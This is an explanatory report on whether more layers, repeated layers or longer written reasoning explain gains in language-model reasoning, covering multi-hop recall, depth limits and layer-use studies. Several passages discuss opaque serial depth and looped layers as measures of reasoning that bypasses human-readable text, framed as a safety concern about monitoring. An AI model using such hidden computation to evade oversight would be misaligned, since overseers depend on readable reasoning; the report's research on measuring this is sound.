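# Extra layers, latent reasoning and test-time computation as sources of gains in AI reasoning

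## The question and the three ways to give a model more steps

A large language model is a neural network that writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Nearly all current models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. When a new transformer reasons much better than its predecessor, the improvement can have several causes. Its developers may have added more layers, the processing stages through which every piece of text passes, run the same layers more than once, or let the model write longer working before it answers. They may instead have improved only its training. The cause of such improvements became a public dispute in September 2026, when a news outlet reported that the design of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra included repeated layers. Hashim (2026) explains the report for lay readers in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned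 about it?* and credits written reasoning with most of the reasoning advances of the two years before it.

More layers, repeated layers and longer written working all give a model more sequential steps, meaning steps that each need the result of the one before. Some questions require such steps, and researchers test models with questions like "What is the currency of the native country of the widow of the singer of 'Imagine'?" Anyone who has not memorised the answer has to find four facts in order. John Lennon sang "Imagine", Yoko Ono is his widow, she comes from Japan, and Japan uses the yen. Looking up a thousand facts at once does not help much, because the relevant country is unknown until the widow has been identified.

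### How a transformer produces a token

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of up to tens of thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each token's vector separately. Both steps have their own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each step adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the term residual stream for the original vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so layer 60 can use something that layer 12 added. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers.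 After the last layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. The whole run, from input to one new token, is called a forward pass.

Within a forward pass, each layer can use only the results of earlier layers. Layer 40 can use what layers 1 to 39 have computed, both for its own token and (through attention) for earlier tokens, but layer 10 can't use anything layer 40 has computed. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes this as a grid, with layers stacked upward and tokens running to the right. Hidden computation can move up or right, but never down. Results can return to the bottom layer only through a written token, which the model takes as new input.

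The lookups in the "Imagine" question therefore have to fit into the stack of layers in a workable order. There is direct evidence that models chain facts in this way. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Internal features for "Dallas is in Texas" fed into others for "the capital of Texas is Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento, so the model was using the intermediate fact and had not simply memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

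A model can also run out of layers before it finishes a chain of steps. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied two-fact questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They copied internal vectors into a second prompt that elicits a description, to find the layer at which a name first became readable. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the intermediate name (Lennon in this example) appeared on average at about layer 8 when the model answered correctly, and the final answer at about layer 17. When a model knew both facts separately but failed on the combined question, they moved a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one. In up to 66% of these failures, some such move produced the right answer. That figure is an upper bound because it counts a success if any choice of layers worked, but it suggests that the model often had the knowledge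 and reached the intermediate name too late to use it.

A model does not necessarily recall each fact in its own group of layers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of probe to questions with up to four facts. On four-fact questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable on the question's last word at around layer 4, slightly before the first intermediate name became readable on the word for the subject. Their explanation is that early layers recall many loosely related facts at once, including some further down the chain, and later attention steps select among them. So a model can sometimes reach "yen" by association, without settling on Yoko Ono first. The number of layers limits how long a strict chain can be, but we can't infer from it how many facts a model will manage in practice.

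### New layers, repeated layers and written tokens

Executed depth, the number of layer applications in one forward pass including repeats, is useful for comparing designs. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a four-layer transformer, which normally has an executed depth of four. If the middle two layers run three times, a token goes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the executed depth is eight with only four sets of weights. A model built this way is called a looped transformer. The one in this example matches an ordinary eight-layer model in depth but not in stored knowledge.

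Written reasoning, or chain of thought, adds steps by running more forward passes, while the number of layers executed per token stays the same. After the model writes "the singer is John Lennon", the next forward pass starts from the first layer with that name already in its input. Every lookup can then use all the layers, including whichever ones hold the relevant fact.

All three routes require more computation, but they differ in what else they require. One less obvious requirement is memory for the KV cache ("keys and values"), which stores data about earlier tokens so that attention need not recompute it. Each layer application normally needs its own entry for each earlier token. The table starts from a 100-layer model.

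| Change | Weights to store | Computation | KV cache | Can a person read the intermediate result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 100 new layers | About double | About double per token | About double | No |
| Run the same 100 layers twice | Unchanged | About double per token | About double, unless the loops share entries | No |
| Write more tokens | Unchanged | One more 100-layer pass for each token | 100 more entries for each token | Usually |

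Extra layers and loops also increase the computation needed for training. Longer written reasoning adds much of its computation at test time, when the model is answering, so a developer can reserve it for hard questions. Each token takes one pass through the model, so the routes draw on the same computation budget. For example, 1,000 tokens at an executed depth of 100 use 100,000 layer applications, as do 500 tokens at a depth of 200, where the model does more computation between tokens but writes fewer of them.

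Writing out the steps also limits how much information passes from one step to the next. If a model chooses from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each choice conveys at most about 17 bits, while the vector behind it holds thousands of numbers. Attention eases this limit, because the model can still use the lower-layer vectors of earlier tokens when it processes later ones. But anything that only the top layers worked out has to go through the text to reach the bottom layers again. Loops avoid this limit by skipping the text, which worries safety researchers because the text is the part a person can read.

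Astral Codex Ten points out that new layers can store additional knowledge, while repeated layers only reuse what they already hold, an advantage the table shows only indirectly. For the "Imagine" question, a second run might be enough, because once the model has found Yoko Ono, the layers that store people's countries get another chance to supply Japan. A second run can't help if the model never learned where she comes from. The blog estimates that doubling depth gains 0.03 of a model generation with loops and 0.25 with real layers, but it got these numbers by asking a chatbot, so they aren't evidence. The size of the gap has to be judged from the measured comparisons, which come later.

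Making a model bigger in other ways adds almost no steps. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, build on a measure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced, opaque serial depth: the longest chain of computation that a model can carry out between two points that people can read. They break the network into elementary two-input operations and count the longest path. Adding up *n* numbers in pairs takes about log₂ *n* rounds, so for a standard transformer the depth comes to roughly

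L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the length of the vectors and S the length of the text in tokens (the half-brackets mean rounding up). With 100 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 82 operations and the total is 8,200. Doubling the length of the vectors raises it to 8,600. Doubling the layers, or running them all twice, raises it to 16,400. Writing more tokens leaves it where it was, because every token is a readable point.

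The same goes for a mixture of experts, a design that stores many alternative feed-forward blocks and uses only a few of them for each token. Such a model can store far more parameters (weights) than it uses on each token, with no more layers than before. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that these models probably have lower serial depth than dense models, which use all their weights on every token. A large parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how many steps a model can take. Sheffield and colleagues found that serial depth in open-weight models, whose designs are public, has grown so slowly in recent years that doubling it with loops would equal years of ordinary growth.

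The remaining cause, better training, adds no steps but can change how far a model gets in the steps it has. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports an experiment that taught Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o invented facts, so that the models could not have memorised the combined answers. Without written reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with one they already knew. Each model had the same number of layers in both cases, and only the way it had acquired the facts differed. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) traces failures of this sort to fine-tuning, the additional training that teaches new facts, which leaves the name linking the two facts to emerge in too late a layer. If training can move that name to an earlier layer, a model that can do more without written reasoning does not necessarily have more layers.

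### What counts as a step change

In this report, a step change is a rise in measured ability well above the earlier trend within one model generation. The closest concept in the research literature is the older idea of an emergent ability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) quotes the usual definition, from Jason Wei and colleagues in 2022: an ability that small models lack and larger ones have, with performance near random up to some critical scale and well above random afterwards. That definition concerns model size, whereas a step change may come from any cause, including a new design at the same size.

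A benchmark score can jump suddenly even when a model's accuracy on each step improves steadily. Suppose that a model completes each lookup in the "Imagine" question with probability *p*, that the lookups succeed or fail independently, and that any error makes the answer wrong. The chance of a correct answer is then *p*⁴. A model that gets each step right half the time scores 6%. At 70% per step it scores 24%, and at 90% it scores 66%. On a ten-step question the same three models score 0.1%, 3% and 35%. Someone who looked only at the ten-step benchmark would see two models that almost always fail followed by a capable one, although per-step accuracy rose by 20 points each time.

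In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that most reported emergence came about in this way. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one collection appeared under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match with the target text and one that gives full marks or none on a multiple-choice question. When the researchers rescored the same GPT-3 family answers to arithmetic problems by how many digits needed correcting, the sudden jump became a smooth climb. With more test questions, even the small models that had seemed to score zero scored above chance.

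Real models fit the simple formula only loosely. Liu and colleagues measured Llama 3 8B's accuracy on questions for which it could recall each fact separately. It answered 59% of the two-fact questions correctly (609 of 1,029). If each fact is one step, that implies a success rate of about 77% per step, and the formula then predicts 46% for three facts and 35% for four. The model scored 41% on both. Steps are evidently not independent, and the associative recall that Liu and colleagues describe may keep the four-fact score up.

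The mirage argument has not settled the matter, because some jumps remain when the scoring rule changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tests on two multiple-choice benchmarks using smooth measures, such as the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Performance still rose sharply once the model's general prediction error in training fell below a certain point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes that appear together in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Berti and colleagues prefer to ask whether an identifiable internal mechanism accounts for an ability, rather than rely on performance curves. Researchers have yet to apply this test to most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list.

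Zhao, Qin and colleagues provide the most telling evidence on layers in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). They trained hundreds of copies of small transformers to add long numbers, varying only the random starting point and the size, and tested them on longer numbers than any in training. Some copies learned a general method and others did not, and the two groups stayed distinct under a continuous measure of error. No single-layer copy learned the method, however wide it was. At a fixed width, successful copies appeared abruptly at three layers, and further layers made success gradually more likely.

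So extra depth can produce a real jump when a task needs more steps than the model has. But these were tiny models, and a frontier model with around a hundred layers is far above the minimum for addition. Developers usually train one full-size copy of a model, and in Zhao's experiments two copies of the same design could end up in different groups. When models are near the minimum depth for a task, part of an apparent jump between two generations may therefore be luck, although the larger models in the study succeeded much more consistently.

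## How much reasoning fits in a fixed number of layers

Zhao and colleagues found by experiment that their small models needed a minimum number of layers to add long numbers. For several other tasks, theorists have calculated how many layers a transformer needs. That number depends mainly on how much of the task the transformer can do in parallel.

### Following a chain of links

Suppose a text lists, in scrambled order, who reports to whom in a large company. Ann reports to Ben, Ben to Cal, Cal to Dee, and so on, and the question is who sits eight levels above Ann. A transformer could follow one link per layer, finding Ben in the first layer, Cal in the second, and the answer in the eighth. With twice as many layers, it could follow a chain twice as long.

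A faster method is path doubling. In the first layer, every person's token looks up that person's boss, so Ann's token holds "Ben", Ben's holds "Cal" and Cal's holds "Dee". In the second layer, Ann's token looks at Ben's token and picks up "Cal", who is two levels above her. Every other token does the same in parallel, so Cal's token now holds the person two levels above Cal. In the third layer, Ann's token looks at Cal's and picks up the person four levels above her, and in the fourth layer it picks up the person eight levels above her.

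With path doubling, each extra layer doubles the length of the chain a model can follow, so doubling the number of layers roughly squares that length. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, prove that log₂ *k* + 1 layers are enough for a chain of *k* links in a task of this type. The last column of the table uses their formula.

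| Layers | Longest chain at one link per layer | Longest chain with path doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 128 |
| 16 | 16 | 32,768 |
| 32 | 32 | About 2.1 billion |

Path doubling works only if the model can start computing each link at some token before it has determined whether it needs that link. The company list allows this because everyone's name is in the text, but in the "Imagine" question no token stands for Yoko Ono until the model has identified her. Such questions are closer to the middle column, apart from the associative shortcuts that Liu and colleagues found.

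Small transformers do learn path doubling. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*, trained models with two to six layers on a letter puzzle. In the string "baebcabebdea", the first hop goes from the final "a" back to the previous "a" and lands on the letter after it, "b". The second goes from that "b" back to the previous "b" and lands on "c". Four-layer models managed four hops, five-layer models eight, and six-layer models 16. Their attention patterns resembled the intermediate results that path doubling would produce.

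On a benchmark of only 16-hop puzzles, the five-layer model would therefore fail and the six-layer model would succeed. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) reports an equally sharp limit for models that judge whether two points in a network are connected. Models with *L* layers were more than 99% accurate on points less than 3^*L* steps apart and unreliable on points further apart. Going from two layers to three raises the limit from nine steps to 27. In principle, then, a small increase in depth can sharply improve accuracy on questions just past the old limit.

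### What theorists have proved

Proofs about the limits of transformers come from circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the circuits that can solve them. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These problems can be solved by circuits whose depth stays the same as the input gets longer and whose size grows only polynomially with its length. Most theorists believe that some simple sequential problems lie outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

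*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) covers two such problems. One is recognising regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check in a single pass. A hard case is equivalent to tracking five cards through a long series of shuffles and reporting their final order. The other is graph connectivity, which means deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network. Checking whether a conclusion follows from a set of "if A then B" rules requires the same computation. If the standard conjectures hold, no fixed number of layers can solve either problem for inputs of every length.

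Merrill and Sabharwal prove that depth proportional to log *n* is enough, where *n* is the length of the string or the number of points in the network. The model combines neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers. Connectivity takes 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 18 layers. The proofs use a slightly idealised transformer, in which attention divides evenly among the best-matching tokens and numerical precision grows with the length of the input.

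These formulas also give the largest problem that a model with a given number of layers could handle. The first covers strings of up to 64 symbols with 32 layers and 262,144 with 80. (Merrill and Sabharwal ignore the rounding and give 107 and 440,000.) For connectivity, the limits are 128 points and 2.1 billion. Merrill and Sabharwal call the limits at 80 layers practically unbounded, but their method for connectivity also needs *n*³ blank tokens as working space. That means about two million tokens for 128 points and around 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion, so a model would run out of memory long before it ran out of layers.

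Adding width is a poor substitute for adding depth. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a model with fixed depth stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially with the input length *n*. They also prove that writing out a number of reasoning tokens proportional to log *n* does not add the power that the same number of extra layers would.

Sanford and colleagues explain why depth matters by comparing transformers with a network of parallel computers, each with too little memory to hold the whole input. In every round, each computer computes and then sends messages to the others. The researchers prove that a transformer with *R* + 1 layers can carry out any procedure that takes *R* rounds, provided each computer's memory is small enough. Conversely, the network can simulate an *L*-layer transformer in a number of rounds proportional to *L*. A layer is therefore roughly equivalent to one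 round of parallel computation.

This equivalence lets theorists apply a well-known conjecture about parallel computers to transformers. The conjecture is that distinguishing one ring of *N* points from two rings half that size takes a number of rounds proportional to log *N*. If it is true, transformers of moderate width can't solve connectivity with much less than logarithmic depth. The width condition is needed because the proofs allow each token's own computation to be arbitrarily powerful, so if a vector were large enough to hold the whole input, one token could solve the problem by itself.

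Some problems don't seem to have a parallel shortcut. One is working out the output of a logical circuit whose gates feed into one another. Even logarithmic depth isn't enough for this unless the complexity classes NC and P are the same, and most theorists think they differ. For such problems, extra depth probably can't give the exponential gains of path doubling.

Merrill and Sabharwal also tested their theory by training ordinary transformers on the shuffling task. They counted a length as solved if the model was at least 95% accurate, and kept the best of several training runs. The depth *d* needed for strings of length *n* followed the formula *d* = 4.8 log₂ *n* − 15.8, so every 4.8 extra layers doubled the length. According to this fit, six layers handle about 23 symbols and 24 layers about 310. Doubling the width added only about seven symbols each time. At that rate, a six-layer model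 would need vectors of more than 500 trillion numbers to reach 310 symbols.

If the same trend held up to 100 layers, far beyond the tested range, the model could track about 18 million shuffles. Frontier models with around a hundred layers should therefore have enough depth for tasks that allow path doubling. For a task that must be done one link at a time, going from 100 layers to 110 adds at most ten links. The extra layers would turn failure into success only on questions whose chains end within those ten links, and only if the model had already been using all its layers and could not write out its working.

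### Counting the steps between readable points

Layers are an imprecise unit because different designs do different amounts of work in each one. Opaque serial depth instead counts the elementary operations performed in sequence between readable points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it as the depth of the shallowest circuit of these operations, of reasonable size, that computes the same function as the network. They limit the size because a large enough circuit could look up every answer in a table and so appear to do very little sequential work.

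Consider a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output.

- Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple non-linear function. That makes 2 operations in sequence.
- Each neuron in the second hidden layer multiplies four numbers by their weights (1 operation, since the multiplications happen in parallel), adds them up in pairs (2) and applies the non-linear function (1), for a total of 4.
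- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds them up (2), for a total of 3.

The depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. This is only an upper bound because a shallower circuit might compute the same function, and finding the shallowest one is generally impractical.

For a transformer with *L* layers, *T* tokens and vectors of length *D*, the bound grows as O(*L*(log *T* + log *D*)), the same form as the formula by Sheffield and colleagues without the constants. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out the full sum by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, at the maximum text length.

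| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

Almost all of the increase comes from the number of layers. In the 27B model, doubling the length of the text adds 20 operations, while one more layer adds about 185.

The figure of 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B is not a count of reasoning steps. In the 1B model, nearly half of the 169 operations in a typical layer only rescale vectors to a standard size. The totals also depend on the counting method. An automatic calculator that Brown-Cohen and colleagues built gives results about 28% higher than their hand calculation, while the formula by Sheffield and colleagues in the previous section gives only about half as many operations per layer. The mixture-of-experts model came out shallower than Gemma 3 12B in good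 part because it had 28 layers to Gemma's 48.

The bound also depends on a judgement about which points in the computation people can read. If a model passed hidden vectors from one reasoning step to the next instead of words, and people couldn't interpret them, the bound would grow with the number of steps. Opaque serial depth is most useful as an upper limit on how much sequential work a model could do that people can't read. It gives little information about how much of that work the model actually does.

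### A controlled test on synthetic mathematics

In July 2024, Ye, Xu and colleagues at Meta and elsewhere tested the effect of depth directly in *Physics of Language Models*. They generated a dataset, iGSM, of school-style word problems about quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom. Generating the problems let them control how many operations a solution needed and ensure that no test problem shared a solution template with the training data. All arithmetic was modulo 23 to keep the numbers small. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch to write out full solutions to problems of up to 21 operations, then tested them on problems of up to 32.

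On the 32-operation problems with the question at the end, a four-layer model scored 27%. Models of about the same size with eight, 12, 16 and 20 layers scored 83%, 88%, 90% and 91%. A 20-layer model with roughly half as many weights as the four-layer one scored 87%, so the advantage came from depth, not size. Most of the gain came between four and eight layers, and each further addition brought less.

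Ye and colleagues suggest that depth mattered so much, even though the models wrote out every step, because a model must plan before it writes, working backwards from the question to find which quantities it needs. To test this, they trained small classifiers to predict, from the vectors at each layer, whether the answer depended on a given quantity. The classifiers were accurate at early layers for quantities one or two links from the question, but for quantities up to eight links away, accuracy improved only in deeper layers.

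They qualify this result in two ways. A single layer may do more than one planning step, so eight links may take fewer than eight layers. Also, if the training solutions spelled out the backward planning, the model would no longer need the depth to do it internally.

Later work also found that depth helps. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) built a simpler version of the problems, with symbols instead of English and chains of dependencies no more than four deep. Models with one, two, four and eight layers scored 24.5%, 54.0%, 71.3% and 73.2%, compared with about 14% for random guessing. The deeper models also had more weights, but a single layer run eight times also scored 73.2%. As in the earlier study, the gains shrank once the models had enough layers for the problems.

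*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tested whether the behaviour carries over to an ordinary language model. In the experiment, iGSM problems replaced 0.09% of the training data of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The model also solved problems longer than any it had trained on. The experiment did not vary the number of layers, so it supports using iGSM as a test but not the conclusion about depth.

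The evidence for planning has held up less well. Ye and colleagues found that their models almost never computed an unneeded quantity, and took this as a sign of planning. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues point out in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) that the training solutions never contained unnecessary steps either. When they trained models on solutions with extra steps, the models wrote extra steps too. They also changed which quantity the question asked for without changing the rest of the problem. On 20-operation problems, this raised the share of correct solutions that contained unnecessary steps from 0.4% to 3.7%. Nearly all of these steps belonged to the calculation for the original question, which suggests that the models had partly learned to compute towards whatever quantity came last in the chain.

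Puduppully and colleagues' model scored 58% on the hardest problems in the easier of the two iGSM sets, where a 12-layer model from the original study had scored 78%. They did not vary depth or repeat the layer-by-layer probing, so the finding that deeper models do better still stands. Planning remains a plausible explanation, but the short solutions are weak evidence for it.

### What a network can do and what training finds

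A proof that some set of weights would solve a problem doesn't guarantee that training will find those weights. For the chain task above, Wang and colleagues prove that training only on the longest chains can require a number of examples or computing steps that grows exponentially with the length of the chain. This holds for every method in a broad class that includes standard models of gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. Roughly speaking, a model that has learned 15 of 16 links still gives answers that look random, so it gets almost no signal that it is on the right track. If the training data also includes shorter chains, the requirement grows only polynomially, even though the network and its depth are the same.

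*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) shows the same gap in practice. The researchers trained six-layer models to find the next step on a route through a network of points. A model trained on ordinary random networks did badly on longer routes, which such networks rarely contain, while a model trained on carefully balanced examples was almost perfect. The researchers found that the second model used a version of path doubling, in which each layer merged the sets of reachable points that earlier layers had found. But training failed more often on larger networks, and adding parameters did not help. Letting the models write intermediate steps made the task easier to learn but did not remove the difficulty on large networks.

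Models can also learn a shortcut instead of the full method. In the connectivity experiments with the 3^*L* limit, the trained weights combined a search procedure with a rule of thumb. Having enough layers therefore makes a solution possible but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. If the model has learned a shortcut, extra layers may make no difference.

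## What extra layers do in trained language models

Deeper language models score higher on average. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tried to predict the public leaderboard scores of 132 open base models (models without later training as assistants) from the number of layers, the length of the vectors and the size of the feed-forward blocks. The number of layers was a highly significant predictor (p < 0.0001), and it remained one when they allowed for differences between model families. This doesn't prove that depth caused the higher scores, because developers usually train deeper models on more data, and the amount of data was not among the predictors.

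### How fast the returns shrink

A cleaner test changes only the number of layers. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained one design from scratch at four depths and tuned the learning rate separately for each. Perplexity in the table is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. MMLU and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge and school science.

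| Layers | Parameters | Perplexity | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | Effective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 900 million | 13.72 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 12 |
| 16 | 1.2 billion | 13.65 | 25.2% | 31.7% | 13 |
| 24 | 1.7 billion | 13.53 | 26.4% | 32.6% | 15 |
| 32 | 2.3 billion | 13.47 | 27.5% | 34.2% | 18 |

Going from 12 to 32 layers multiplied the number of parameters by about 2.6. The loss, which is the prediction error that training minimises and is equal to the natural logarithm of perplexity, fell by 0.7%, from 2.619 to 2.600. The MMLU scores are hard to interpret because guessing among four options gives 25%.

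Muhtar and colleagues replaced each layer with its best linear approximation and counted the layer as effective if this raised the loss by more than 10%. By this count, 20 extra layers added six effective ones. The count is rough, since they report in one place that 75% of the 12-layer model's layers are effective and in another that all 12 are.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, fitted a formula for how loss depends on depth. They used 203 measurements that other researchers had extracted from DeepMind's 2022 study of its Chinchilla models. The fit gave

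loss = a / width^0.98 + b / depth^1.2 + c / data^0.30 + floor

where width is the length of the vectors, data is the number of training tokens, and the floor is the error that remains because text is partly unpredictable. The uncertainty on the depth exponent is ±0.3. When they left out the first and last layers, which behave differently from the rest, the exponent was 1.1 ± 0.2. The part of the loss that depends on depth is therefore roughly proportional to one divided by the number of layers.

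The next table shows what this means for larger models. It sets the depth term at 100 units for a 50-layer model.

| Layers | Depth term if the exponent is 1 | Depth term if the exponent is 1.2 | Reduction from ten more layers (exponent 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 16.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 44 | 4.5 |
| 200 | 25 | 19 | 1.2 |

Adding ten layers to a 50-layer model helps about 14 times as much as adding ten to a 200-layer model. Extra layers also reduce only one of the four terms. Halving the width and depth terms requires doubling both width and depth, which takes about eight times as many parameters. Each term then falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of model size, an exponent close to the 0.34 that the Chinchilla study measured directly.

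Liu and colleagues excluded the 40 measurements with the highest loss from the fit because they did not follow the same pattern as the rest. Most of these came from early in training. Width and depth rose together in the Chinchilla models, so separating their effects depends on the assumed formula. Still, the fit predicted held-out measurements to within about 0.4%.

### Composition, smooth procedure or averaging

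Liu and colleagues consider three accounts of why extra layers reduce loss.

- **Composition.** Each layer builds on the results of the one before, and a deeper model reaches results that a shallower one can't.
- **Smooth procedure.** The layers together approximate one continuous transformation, much as many short straight lines approximate a curve. More layers make the approximation closer.
- **Averaging.** The layers make similar, noisy attempts at the same transformation, and with more layers more of the noise cancels out.

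If layers work by composition, easy tokens should stop changing after a few layers while hard ones continue. To test this, Liu and colleagues ran about two million tokens of web text through Pythia-410M, a 24-layer research model, and measured the angle by which each layer turned each token's vector. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers all turned the vector by similar small angles. The other 0.4% stopped changing early, and those the researchers inspected were the first tokens of documents. Composition would also mean that a deeper model keeps the steps of a shallower one and adds new ones. Across Pythia models of different sizes, however, the average turn per middle layer shrank roughly in inverse proportion to depth.

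Both remaining accounts predict small, even steps. But if the layers carried out a smooth procedure, neighbouring layers should also push the vector in similar directions. Liu and colleagues found little relation between those directions.

The accounts also predict different exponents for how loss falls with depth. Under averaging, each of *n* layers contributes an independent error of about 1/*n*. These errors partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of their number, to √*n* × 1/*n* = 1/√*n*. Near its minimum, loss rises with the square of the error, so it falls as 1/*n*. Under a smooth procedure, each layer's error comes from replacing a short piece of curve with a straight line and is about 1/*n*². These errors add up in the same way, to √*n* × 1/*n*² = 1/*n*^1.5, so the loss falls as 1/*n*³.

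Liu and colleagues confirmed both predictions by training small networks without attention, 6 to 48 layers deep, to imitate a fixed 128-layer network. When every layer of the fixed network had its own random weights, the exponent stayed close to 1. When all its layers had the same weights, which makes the transformation smooth, the exponent approached 3 by the end of training. The exponent of about 1.2 in language models is therefore evidence for averaging.

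This argument assumes that language models have nearly finished training. In the small networks, a smooth procedure also gave an exponent near 1 when training was incomplete, and training was slowest when the target predictions were sharply peaked. Liu and colleagues also accept that some other mechanism could produce the same pattern.

Layers can average and still do different jobs. Liu and colleagues gave Pythia-12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and found that an earlier group of layers retrieved information about the Space Needle and a later group extracted "Seattle". They suggest that layers form functional groups and that averaging happens within each group. This idea is compatible with the chained lookups in Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA 2 13B. It also implies that new layers mostly enlarge existing groups rather than add another stage of reasoning.

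### Inside Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues studied what individual layers do in Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model that Meta released in 2024. Unless they state otherwise, their results come from ten random problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. They repeated the main measurements on other models, including Llama 3.1 405B and several of Alibaba's Qwen models.

The size of each layer's addition relative to the residual stream was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. The drop was largest for the attention steps. The direction of the additions changed at the same place. Most layers in the first half tended to add vectors that pointed against the stream, which removes information from it. Later layers added vectors that pointed along it, which strengthens what is already there.

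Part of this pattern follows from the design. The stream grows as layers add to it, so an addition of the same size becomes a smaller share of the stream. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) calculated how this growth affects a related score, which measures how much the stream differs from layer to layer. Even if every layer added something unrelated to all the others, a model with *L* layers would score only 2*L*/(*L* + 1), or 1.98 for an 80-layer model. Fifteen of the 16 open models they measured scored 20% to 44% below this ceiling, largely because their layers' additions resembled one another. But a score below 2 does not mean that a model uses only one or two of its layers.

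Csordás and colleagues found more direct evidence by skipping layers. They ran each prompt once normally and once with a single layer removed, then measured how much the additions of every later layer changed. Removing a layer from the first half changed what many later layers did. Removing one from the second half had little effect on later layers, but it changed the model's next prediction about as much as removing one from the first half did. Layers in the second half therefore matter for the output, although they hardly build on one another.

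In a second version of this test, the researchers skipped a layer only for the tokens up to a chosen point and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Layers in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, apart from a few at the top. If these layers computed intermediate results, attention could carry them to later tokens, but only in still higher layers, which may partly explain the weak effect.

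Csordás and colleagues used the logit lens to find out what the second half of the model does. This method applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. The five most likely tokens began to match the final ones near the middle of the model, at about the same point as the other changes. The researchers concluded that the second half mainly refines the probabilities for the next token.

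They then tested whether a model relies more on later layers for harder problems. Their depth score is the average layer number, with each layer weighted by its influence on later tokens, so heavier use of later layers would raise it. They measured the score on MATH, a set of competition problems in five difficulty levels, and MQuAKE, a set of questions that chain a known number of facts, using 20 random examples at each level. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of facts. Twenty examples could miss a small rise, and the MATH levels reflect how hard people find a problem, which may differ from the number of steps it needs.

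They also replaced a single token's vector with an uninformative average at one layer after another, to find the layer after which the token no longer mattered. In an arithmetic example, every token mattered until about the middle of the model, and the later steps of the calculation used no more layers than the earlier ones. The result was less clear for a question that required combining two facts. In both examples, the second half of the model contributed little. Associative recall of the kind reported in *Layer-Order Inversion* could explain why longer chains of facts do not need later layers.

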